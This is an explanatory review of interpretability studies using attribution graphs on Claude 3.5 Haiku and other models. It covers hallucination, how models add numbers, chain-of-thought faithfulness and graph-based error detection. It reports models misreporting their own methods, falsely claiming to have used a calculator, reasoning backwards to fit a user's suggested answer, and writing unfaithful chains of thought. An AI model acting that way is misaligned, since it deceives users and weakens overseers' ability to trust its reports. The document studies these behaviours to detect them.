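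The intervention also doesn't show why Haiku failed to name a real paper. Suppressing the known-answer features replaced a false answer with a refusal, which is an improvement but still leaves the question unanswered. Haiku may have encoded a correct title and failed to retrieve it, as Calderon and colleagues found with many facts in other models. In that case, the intervention stops Haiku from giving a false answer but doesn't fix the retrieval failure.

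### When the cause is a silent feature

The Karpathy case shows a limitation of attribution graphs. Haiku gave a false answer partly because its "can't answer" features were suppressed, but by default a graph includes only active features, so it omits them.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a single "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1.0. In the question about Batson, it receives 2.5 from the general conversation features and 1.0 from the "unknown name" features. Its preactivation is 3.5, so it is active and promotes the apology. In the question about Karpathy, it receives the same 2.5, only 0.3 from the "unknown name" features, and −2.2 from the known-answer features. Its preactivation is 0.6, below the threshold, so its activity is zero.

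The feature has zero activity, so it contributes nothing to any later node, and the graph for the false title will leave it out. That graph can show why Haiku chose one title over another, but not why Haiku offered a title at all. It may also leave out the known-answer features. Their main effect was to suppress a feature that isn't in the graph, so they could appear to have little influence on the output, and pruning could remove them.

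Inactive features are still missing if the graph is built from the difference between two logits, as the *circuit-tracer* library allows. For example, one could subtract the logit for "I", which would begin an apology, from the logit for the first word of the false answer. An inactive feature adds nothing to either logit, so it adds nothing to their difference.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph by hand. It still has a preactivation, and the edges into it still add up to that value. In the example, the graph would clearly show that the −2.2 is why the feature is inactive. Choosing which feature to add is difficult, though. Nearly all of the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder are inactive on any one token, most of them because they have nothing to do with the prompt.

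The Haiku study compared two prompts that differ in one respect, here a known and an unknown name, and looked at features that were active in at least one of them. The "can't answer" features stand out because they are active for Batkin and weak or inactive for Jordan. A graph with these features as its targets then shows what suppressed them.

This works only if the researcher picks a suitable second prompt, which requires some idea of what is missing. Comparing Jordan with an unknown person was natural because Haiku was known to refuse questions about unknown people. An unfamiliar kind of error may have no obvious comparison. Someone investigating the wrong answer about the Boardwalk might suspect that a feature for Oasis had failed to activate, and look for it in a question about Oasis that the model answers correctly. But if the missing feature represented something nobody had thought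 of, that comparison could miss it. Lindsey and colleagues claim that graphs can reveal mechanisms nobody had guessed, and having to guess what is missing reduces that advantage.

A more automatic approach would be to suppress the active features one at a time and record which silent features switch on. This would need many experiments, and it would miss any feature that two others were each strong enough to silence alone. The transcoder's prompt-independent weights are also difficult to use, because they include many connections that play no real role. One obvious filter, which keeps only pairs of features that are often active together, would discard the relevant pairs, those in which one feature keeps the other silent.

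### Tests on other models

Before the Haiku study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features in Gemma 2 that were active almost exclusively on known entities or on unknown ones. Increasing a known-entity feature during a question about a made-up athlete made hallucination more likely, as it later did in Haiku. The basic finding therefore doesn't depend on one model or on Anthropic's transcoder.

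An experiment on a newer version of Gemma gives stronger causal evidence. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked Gemma-4-12B about 42 well-known Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 who did not exist. He used the average difference between the model's internal states for the well-known names and for the others as a direction representing familiarity. He then added or subtracted this direction at one layer while the model wrote its answer.

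Pushing towards unfamiliarity raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards familiarity lowered the rate for the other two groups from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies. Pushes of the same size in random directions never produced a refusal and mostly turned the text into nonsense, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model.

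But Brzezinka applied the change at every token position and tested it on the same names he had used to find the direction. He says the result shows what the direction can do, but does not establish that the model's own representation of familiarity normally determines whether it refuses.

His results for other models are harder to reconcile with a general account. He trained probes to distinguish real from invented names in the largest model of each of four families. Given one name of each kind, the probes ranked the real one as more familiar 86–93% of the time. Yet three of these models (Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B) never refused in 1,600 answers each, so there was no refusal for the familiarity information to switch off.

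Even in Gemma-4-12B, refusal depended on the type of question. The model refused 52–64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. Cities may be easier to recognise, but Brzezinka interprets the gap as a special caution about biographies. If he is right, refusal is not this model's default for every question.

Detecting an invented name can even work against refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction at layer 25 of a model that perfectly separated fake entities from real ones. For fake entities, this direction lowered the logits of words that would begin a refusal and pushed the output towards a fabricated answer. Much of the model's internal state went towards repeating the name. For a question about the capital of "Norlandia", reading out the state at layer 25 gave the fragment "Nor" a probability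 of about 99%.

Results from Qwen3-1.7B most directly challenge the idea that models refuse by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gave this model 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after its training data ended. It refused 147 of them, all about the later events. It refused none of the questions about obscure earlier facts and got about two thirds of them wrong. For example, Rod Steiger won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, but the model confidently named someone else.

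Kazei also searched 32,768 autoencoder features for ones that distinguished refusals from wrong answers. One feature was active on every refusal and promoted the words that usually begin a refusal. He found no comparable feature for wrong answers, only features for topics and phrasing. He concludes that this model answers by default and that refusal is a special state, the reverse of what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku.

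The autoencoder accounted for only about half the variation in the model's internal states, so it could have missed a feature for wrong answers. The pattern of refusals is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on the autoencoder. It also helps explain the Polish results, in which the larger Qwen3 model never refused. If refusal in this model family depends on a recent date, an unfamiliar name may have no effect.

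Another experiment supports the distinction between refusing and knowing. When Kazei pushed the model's internal state away from refusal, correct answers stayed correct but most refusals became wrong answers, so switching off refusal didn't bring out hidden knowledge. Applied to Haiku, this would mean that the known-answer features control whether the model answers but don't supply the answer.

Kazei suggests that post-training determines which response is the default. He groups Llama 3.2 3B with Haiku and Gemma because Llama refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. This is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, since Qwen3-1.7B also refused questions about later events, though no others.

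In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the highest logit among words that begin an admission of ignorance with the highest among all other words. On average, the models leaned towards answering on 27% of unanswerable questions. They then identified the attention heads and MLPs that mattered most for this choice, typically about 5% of the total. Those that favoured answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

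This looks like the opposite of Haiku, where refusal is in place first and recognition has to remove it, but the two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Nguyen and colleagues tracked the build-up by counting what each component wrote directly towards the output words, so a "can't answer" signal could be present by the middle of the model but show up in the count only when later layers turned it into the words of a refusal. Their questions also differed from those put to Haiku. Some had no definite answer and others lacked a document needed to answer them, so familiarity with a name did not separate the answerable questions from the rest.

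## Addition: how the model computes a sum and misreports its method

Labels such as "can't answer" in the hallucination study are hard to check, but labels for two-digit addition features can be tested on every possible problem, because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 problems in the form "calc: 36+59=" and plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign against the two numbers.

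For this set of problems, an operand plot shows every case in which a feature is active. A feature that depends on only one of the numbers produces horizontal or vertical stripes. A diagonal line means the feature responds to a particular sum, and a regular grid means it responds to particular last digits.

### Following 36+59 through the graph

The graph for 36+59 starts with features that represent each number's last digit, exact value and approximate size. Several paths then run in parallel.

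One path works out the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 drives a feature for adding a number ending in 9. The second feature feeds a "lookup table" feature, written "_6 + _9", which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The lookup feature promotes a feature for sums ending in 5.

A second path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 feed a lookup feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which promotes a feature for sums near 92. A third path makes a similar but somewhat more precise estimate.

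The paths join near the output. 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5, so the two partial answers together determine the sum. Features for sums ending in 95 become active, and Haiku answers "95".

In this account, the model never carries a one as the schoolbook method does. The last-digit path can't distinguish 95 from 85, so the tens digit has to come from the size paths.

### Why there has to be a lookup step

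It might seem simpler for a "sum ends in 5" feature to read the two numbers directly. Ameisen and colleagues show why this can't work in general. Before the threshold, a feature only adds up its inputs, so if it reads the numbers $a$ and $b$ directly, its preactivation has the form

$$p(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the contributions of the two numbers and $c$ is a constant. It follows that

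$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4),$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" is active on 1+4 and on 2+3. Both preactivations on the left are then above the threshold, so at least one of those on the right must be too. But 1+3 is 4 and 2+4 is 6, so the feature would also respond to a wrong sum. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

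A lookup feature responds to one combination of inputs. If it receives 1.0 when the first number ends in 6 and another 1.0 when the second ends in 9, and its threshold is 1.5, it is active only when both conditions hold. A later feature can then respond to any of the combinations that give the same result, such as 6+9 and 7+8.

The argument shows that some intermediate step is necessary, but not that the underlying model uses the lookup table. The transcoder's features are subject to the same constraint, so the lookup table could just be how the transcoder satisfies it.

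### Changing parts of the sum

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features in Haiku to the negative of their original activity. When they did this to the "_6" features, the rest of the last-digit path weakened, including the "_6 + _9" lookup and the features for sums ending in 5. The size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98.

The tens digit stayed 9 while the last digit changed, which is good evidence that separate paths supply them. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. Reversing a feature's sign also goes further than removing it, so there is little reason to expect the model to behave as if it had been given a different sum. For example, the 8 would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself once the 6 was gone, since 9+9 is 18. But the same reasoning predicts 92 when the "_9" features are suppressed, since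 6+6 is 12, and Haiku answered 91.

Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the inputs weakened the size path but not the last-digit path. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" lookup spread Haiku's answers over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if the other paths still supplied the approximate size of the sum.

Lindsey and colleagues found a cleaner test of the lookup feature in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature was active just before the year of publication. That year is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding, so its last digit is the last digit of 6 + 9, which is 5. When the researchers replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with one for "_9 + _9", Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit matches the label, which makes this much better evidence for the label than the 98 is.

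The same study shows that a model sometimes has to use a sum in a further calculation instead of outputting it. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly continues with 27. Its features for 4+5 promote the output "9", but they also feed into features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Other features, which detect the type of expression, favour the intermediate use. If these detecting features were too weak, the model could presumably add correctly and still give the wrong answer.

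### From one sum to all of them

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so the graph for 36+59 doesn't reveal how Haiku adds other numbers. For that, Ameisen and colleagues turned to global weights, the part of the connection between two features that is the same on every prompt. For features $s$ and $t$ of a cross-layer transcoder, the weight is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t,$$

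which is the sum of the source's decoder vectors over the layers before the target, multiplied by the target's encoder vector.

Most of these weights are hard to interpret. All the features write to the same residual stream, so even two that are never active together can have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. For addition, they avoided much of it by keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense and showed a more general form of the pattern from 36+59. Features for single numbers feed lookup features, which feed features for sums, which promote the answer. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers.

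This makes it much less likely that the graph for 36+59 was a lucky example. But these weights cover only direct paths at one token position, so they leave out the attention heads that carry information about the two numbers to the equals sign.

The plots also exposed the labelling mistakes mentioned earlier. From text examples alone, the researchers had mistaken a "_6 + _9" feature for a general "sum ends in 5" feature, because a 5 usually followed. They had also struggled to distinguish between approximate-size features that worked at different scales, and sometimes couldn't tell whether a feature responded only to a few numbers or whether those numbers were just common in the data.

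The first mistake matters most for tracing errors because it confuses a step with its result. If the last digit of a sum were wrong, someone relying on the mistaken label would look for the fault one step too early or too late. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that labels such as "unknown entity" also group together features with different functions.

### Haiku's explanation of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in an ordinary conversation, then asked how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer "95" in this conversation and found the same features as in the shorter prompt.

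The explanation describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it only partly matches the graph. The lookup feature does link 6 and 9 to a final 5, but nothing in the graph resembles the carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. They think Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while training shaped the features that do the adding without requiring them to match those explanations.

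A single conversation can't show how often a model misreports its method. Haiku may also have taken the question as a request for a method of adding, and a graph that captures only part of the computation could have missed a carrying step. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to rely on a model's own account when looking for an error. If Haiku had answered 85, "I forgot to carry the 1" would have sounded convincing, although the graph contains no carrying step. The reasoning a model writes before its answer can also differ from the computation that produces the answer.

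### Heuristics and helices

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already given a similar account of addition without using a transcoder. It studied individual neurons in four open models using activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity with its value from another prompt and measures how the output changes. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic.

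They could match 91% of these neurons to a simple rule, such as "the result is between 150 and 180" or "the first number is even". Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and had less effect on other problems. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Ameisen and colleagues found many of the same rules in Haiku, and mainly added to this work by showing the order in which the rules feed into one another.

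*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) divides the neurons of Llama 3 8B into separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. The units circuit resembles Haiku's last-digit path. The tens circuit is less similar because it contains neurons for exact tens digits, while much of Haiku's graph represents approximate sizes.

Another line of work starts from how models represent numbers. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) described periodic components in these representations. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, then modelled a number $a$ as a point on a helix, with one coordinate that grows with $a$ and pairs of the form

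$$\cos(2\pi a/T),\quad \sin(2\pi a/T)$$

for periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair works like the hand of a clock. The hand with period 10 gives the last digit, and adding a number turns it further round the dial.

They tested this with activation patching in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on 100 pairs of two-digit sums that the model got right. They ran a sum with a different first number, then inserted the helix for the original one. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's actual internal state. So the helix captures most of what the model uses about the first number. But they could not isolate how the model turns the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, which is the step where the transcoder shows lookup features.

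Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, and accept that some of their less important features may be by-products of a periodic representation. Other features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit the periodic description. Both accounts could be partly right, but an error would come from a lookup feature under one and from an inaccurate rotation under the other.

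### Where wrong sums come from

Haiku answered all 10,000 sums correctly, so its circuit explains only correct answers, and there were no natural mistakes to trace. The smaller 18L got 98.6% right. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that its less precise features may be responsible for the errors, but they compared the two models and didn't trace any particular error to its source.

Nikankin and colleagues examined failures more directly by comparing 50 right and 50 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B. On the problems the model got wrong, the relevant neurons together contributed slightly less to the correct answer, even though there were slightly more of them on average. This rules out a shortage of relevant neurons as the cause. But the weaker combined contribution is close to a restatement of the fact that the model favored another answer, and it doesn't identify which step failed.

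Errors in longer sums have a clearer pattern. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models either misaligned the numbers' digits before adding or got a borderline carry wrong, carrying when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when it added up to 10.

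*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of the carry errors, based on a study of Qwen3-4B. This model writes its answer one digit at a time from the left, so it has to anticipate carries from columns it has not yet reached. In the paper's account, the model estimates a continuous quantity and rounds it down to get the carry. If the next two columns add up to 14 and 11, the quantity is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. At 1.98, a small overestimate would turn the carry into 2 and make the digit one too high.

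Probes could often recover the correct digit from the same internal state that produced the wrong one, and checking the decoded quantities against each other corrected some of the errors. This suggests that the correct information survives until late in the computation. But the analysis concentrates on the final layer, where the error appears, so it does not show where the error originated.

Multiplication seems to fail differently. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small models on 16,991 problems and found that the errors did not fit this account of carrying. In small Qwen models, wrong digits in the lower columns mostly had the correct parity (odd or even), while wrong digits in the higher columns tended to be off by one. A clock-like representation with a separate component for parity could produce the first pattern, which would not obviously result from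 a lookup table of whole digits.

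## Chains of thought that do not match the computation

Haiku described its method of addition after it had given the answer, so the description could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, can affect the answer because the model takes its own earlier text as input. For example, a value it wrote two lines earlier becomes an input to the next step.

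*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) calls a chain of thought faithful to the extent that its stated steps match the reasoning that produced the answer. A faithful chain can still contain errors. For example, a model may misremember a date, reason from it exactly as written, and reach a wrong answer. A reader can find that error in the text. In an unfaithful chain, an error in the text may have played no part in the answer, and the step that did go wrong may not appear.

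### Three calculations by Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues compared three chains of thought in which Haiku had to give the value of a function. In one, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64. The graph contained features for taking the square root of 64 that led to the answer, so Haiku seems to have done the calculation it wrote out.

The other two problems required cos(23423), which Haiku can't compute directly. In one, Haiku gave a value and wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers saw no sign of a real calculation in the graph. They think it was guessing, and call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth.

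In the remaining problem, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The problem involved multiplying the cosine by 5, and Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph for the digit 8, features for the suggested 4 combined with features for dividing by 5 to activate a group labelled "4 / 5 → 0.8", which promoted the 8. Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer to a cosine that would produce it. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning.

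They tested this last graph by suppressing each of its main groups of features. Every suppression weakened the groups later in the path. Suppressing the "4 / 5 → 0.8" group made an 8 less likely, and suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved the response away from 0.8.

When the user suggested different answers to the cosine problem, Haiku's chain consistently ended at the new suggestion. With different suggestions for the square-root problem, Haiku always gave the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, although its chain sometimes expressed doubt on the way.

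With the angle in radians, cos(23423) is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. From the original chain alone, one could therefore suspect that Haiku had made a rough but genuine calculation. Varying the user's suggestion tests this, because a genuine calculation would not change with the suggestion.

### When no calculation is visible

The backward reasoning is the best supported of the three accounts, because the graph shows a path that the researchers could suppress. They report no comparable experiment on the calculator claim, where the graph shows no path to suppress. That claim was false regardless of the graph, because Haiku had no calculator. But the conclusion that Haiku guessed the value depends on the absence of a path in the graph.

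Lindsey and colleagues accept that they can't rule out having missed a computation. For example, Haiku might have used the fact that the cosine of a random angle is more often close to 1 or −1 than to 0. If all angles are equally likely, the first decimal digit is 9 about 29% of the time and 0 only about 6% of the time. A model that favoured 9 would still be guessing, but its guess would have some mathematical basis.

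The error nodes or the frozen attention patterns could hide such a computation. Because attention is frozen, the graph for the backward-reasoning case shows how Haiku used the suggested answer but not why it did so. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or for using hints may be involved.

A behavioural experiment would better test the guessing hypothesis. One could ask Haiku for the cosines of many large numbers and compare its answers with the true values. If Haiku's answers were no more accurate than guesses weighted towards values near 1 and −1, there would be little reason to look for a hidden calculation.

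### One graph explains one token

A chain of thought may have hundreds of tokens, each computed in a separate pass, but the graph of the backward reasoning explains only one digit. If the researchers had traced the final 4 instead, they might have found features for 0.8 and for multiplying by 5 leading to it, which would have looked like a faithful calculation. The path would have ended at the token "8" in Haiku's own text, and explaining why Haiku wrote that 8 would take another graph.

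An error can appear in one part of a chain of thought and originate in another. A separate attribution graph for every token would in principle cover the whole chain, but someone would have to interpret all the graphs and connect them. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words. Modern reasoning chains can run to thousands of words, and Anthropic said the method would have to improve to handle them.

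Choosing a few tokens instead requires some idea of where the chain of thought departs from the computation. Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about what they would find in these prompts, so they note that their experiments don't simulate harder audits, in which nobody knows what to look for.

### How often chains are unfaithful

Three chosen examples can't show how common such mismatches are. Arcuschin and colleagues measured this behaviourally, using questions with no planted hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. The questions in each pair compare the same two things in opposite orders, so exactly one answer should be yes. They collected ten responses to every question from each of 15 models.

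When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it compared hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. One of these incorrect answers came with the argument that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each chain of thought looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that something other than the stated argument determined the answer.

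Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no on that type of question, and do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the tracing study, on 7.42%. Models trained to reason at length had lower rates, with 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

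When the researchers raised Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate of unfaithful reasoning increased slightly. On some questions that it had refused to answer for lack of information with the smaller budget, it invented reasons for answering yes or no.

These percentages depend heavily on the wording of the questions. Before the researchers tightened their filter for ambiguous questions, the rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%. Many of the remaining cases may also have another explanation, because reversing a question may change which facts a model recalls. In the median model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts without a change of argument. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that getting a fact right for one question and wrong for its reverse suggests selective use of facts. But their criteria admit only pairs with a large gap in accuracy, so some of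 that pattern follows from how they chose the pairs. The 18% in which the model changed its argument but not its facts are more convincing evidence of unfaithfulness.

The test also misses unfaithful chains that don't lead to contradictory answers. Arcuschin and colleagues describe consistent behaviour as necessary but not sufficient for a chain to match the internal computation. The low rates for reasoning models therefore don't show that nearly all their chains are faithful.

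The same study found a claim similar to the calculator one in competition mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one example with an exponent of 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every exponent from 2 upwards. The chain of thought contained no such examination, but as with the cosine, the network may still have done relevant work that the text doesn't show.

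### Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

Backward reasoning is possible because the user supplied a target. A model could also settle on an answer of its own before it starts to write. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested for this by cutting chains short and checking whether the model's answer changed. If it doesn't change, the rest of the chain was probably unnecessary. The paper cautions that reasoning produced after the conclusion can still be faithful, because it may correctly describe how the model got there.

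In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models four kinds of two-choice question and trained probes to find the early answer in the models' internal state just before the chain of thought began. A probe score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation of the two answers. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on questions about anachronisms and social norms. On logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average, the scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

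To test whether this early information mattered, researchers pushed the model's state towards the opposite answer while it wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than pushes of the same size in unrelated directions did. In one case, the model supported its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

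These invented premises resemble Haiku's cosine example, in that the chain is fitted to a conclusion that came from elsewhere. But the researchers steered the model at every token, including those of the final answer, so they may have biased that answer directly instead of changing an early decision. Early answers can also change. On the anachronism questions, all five models changed their answer more than half the time when given a chain with a mistake in it. In the one reasoning model the researchers tested, the probes had some success but steering had little.

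Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found a different result for multi-step arithmetic in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They gave nine open models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Probes could recover the final answer at most 26% of the time before the chain began, but their best accuracy during the chain was at least 93% for every model. Using activation patching on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers could change the final answer by replacing internal states from the chain, but not by replacing those from the problem statement.

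The two studies are compatible if models settle on an answer early when they can answer without a chain of thought, and compute it as they write when they can't. The weaker probe results for logical deduction fit this explanation only loosely, because a chain helped almost as much on sports questions, where the probes did better. The explanation also doesn't cover Haiku's cosine example, in which the chain included a step the model could not carry out.

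Kudo and colleagues also use a narrower test of faithfulness, asking only whether the final answer depends on the chain, not what determined the chain. Haiku's backward reasoning could pass this test even though the way it obtained the 0.8 was faulty, because its final 4 may well have depended on the 0.8 it had written.

### What a graph adds, and the long chains of reasoning models

A behavioural test shows that Haiku's stated calculation did not determine its cosine value, and it needs no graph. When researchers change the user's suggestion, the chain of thought changes to match. The graph adds the route from the suggestion to the digit, including the division by 5, which gives researchers specific steps to suppress. It also applies to a single chain, whereas the test by Arcuschin and colleagues needs 20 responses and identifies a suspicious pair of questions.

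A graph might also reveal an influence that nobody had thought to vary. That would be its greatest advantage over behavioural tests, but these three cases don't demonstrate it, because the researchers already suspected what they would find.

Nobody appears to have published a full trace of a long chain of thought from a 2026 reasoning model using attribution graphs. Anthropic experimented with such graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but graphs can help investigate a model's behaviour without covering a whole chain. The closest published attempts use smaller models and trace only parts of the text. For instance, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph for each reasoning step to detect faulty steps.

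Even the step-by-step method can need too much memory. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried it on four sets of chains from Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model that is not a specialised reasoning model. On two of the sets, it exceeded the processor's 80 gigabytes of memory. Their own method traces only a few tokens in each sentence, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would change what followed. This reduced the number of traced tokens by 62–69% and peak memory use by about half.

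A trained network then compares the resulting graphs with the model's representations of the written sentences and scores the mismatch. It classified 69–78% of chains correctly, compared with 53–74% for a language model that judged only the text. The labels came from human annotators who looked for observable signs of unfaithfulness, so the result is evidence that the graphs help to predict those judgements, but weaker evidence that they reveal what the model computed.

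Other researchers have studied whole chains from reasoning models without using features. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides a chain into units, such as steps, and estimates how much each unit affects the probability of later ones. In four reasoning models, the first and last steps seemed especially influential. These scores can't show how the network computed a step, but they could help a researcher choose which few tokens in a long chain to study with attribution graphs.

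## Detecting reasoning errors from many attribution graphs

A trained researcher may need an hour or two to understand one attribution graph, and a few chosen cases can't show whether errors have anything in common. In October 2025, Zheng Zhao and colleagues at Meta introduced Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They built a graph for each step of many chains of thought and trained a classifier to predict from the graph's properties whether the step was wrong.

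They argue that attribution graphs predict errors and help explain what went wrong in the computation, and that changing single features can correct these errors. Their evidence for prediction is much stronger than their evidence for the other two claims.

### A graph for every reasoning step

The underlying model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers trained a per-layer transcoder for each of its MLPs, with 131,072 features, of which only the 128 most active are used on any token. They computed the graphs with the *circuit-tracer* library at the last token of each step and kept only the nodes and edges that accounted for about 80% of the influence on the output.

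The classifier doesn't receive the features' labels or identities, only summary statistics:

- Some describe the graph as a whole, such as the number of active features and how uncertain the model is about the next token.
- Others describe the nodes, including how strongly features are active, which layers they are in, and how much influence comes from error nodes.
- The rest describe the graph's shape, such as how densely its nodes are connected and how short the shortest path from a prompt token to the output is.

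The researchers generated arithmetic and true-or-false expressions with 3 to 10 operators, and added word problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. Llama wrote out a solution to each, and a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each step was correct. For the generated expressions, a program also checked whether the partly simplified expression still had the right value, and the researchers kept only the steps on which both checks agreed. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because it is unclear whether a correct calculation that uses a wrong number should count as correct.

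The labels are less certain for GSM8K, where only the larger model judged the steps. People who checked about 700 steps from the generated expressions agreed with that model on 84.1%, which is only fair agreement after allowing for chance. Most disagreements concerned steps that came after a first error, and the final data exclude those steps.

### How well the graphs predict errors

Each score below is the probability that a method rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50%.

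| Task | Steps | Share wrong | CRV | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% |

CRV did better on every task than methods that used only the model's output probabilities or internal states. The result for true-or-false expressions is the least certain, because a test set containing a fifth of the reasoning steps for that task would include only about 50 incorrect steps.

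Even the arithmetic score would produce many false alarms in practice. With a threshold that catches 95% of the wrong steps, CRV also flags 37% of the correct ones. In 1,000 steps containing 12 errors, it would catch about 11 of the errors and flag about 370 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues don't propose CRV as a practical checker, since building the graphs takes far more computation than the alternatives.

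Some of the competing methods may also have been weak. Probes trained on Llama's internal states scored only about 54% on arithmetic, well below a simple untrained measure computed from the logits. Probes in *Physics of Language Models* could detect some mistakes before a solution began, so a better probe might close part of the gap.

The statistics describing the graph's shape mattered least. On arithmetic, removing them lowered the score from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing those about node influence and activity lowered it to 88.3%. Several of the remaining statistics, such as the next token's probability, don't require a graph. The researchers removed one group at a time, so their test doesn't show how well the classifier would do without any information from the edges.

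The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. On GSM8K, it scored 57.0% after training on arithmetic and 44.4%, worse than guessing, after training on true-or-false expressions. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance on arithmetic (90.5%) and matched the specialised classifier on GSM8K (70.6%). CRV is therefore a poor tool for finding unfamiliar errors, because a developer would need labelled examples of a kind of error before it could find more of them.

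*CodeCircuit* (2026) applies much the same idea to programs. It builds a graph for each line of generated code and infers whether the code is correct from similar statistics, including the number of error nodes left after pruning.

### Whether the graphs show where an error arises

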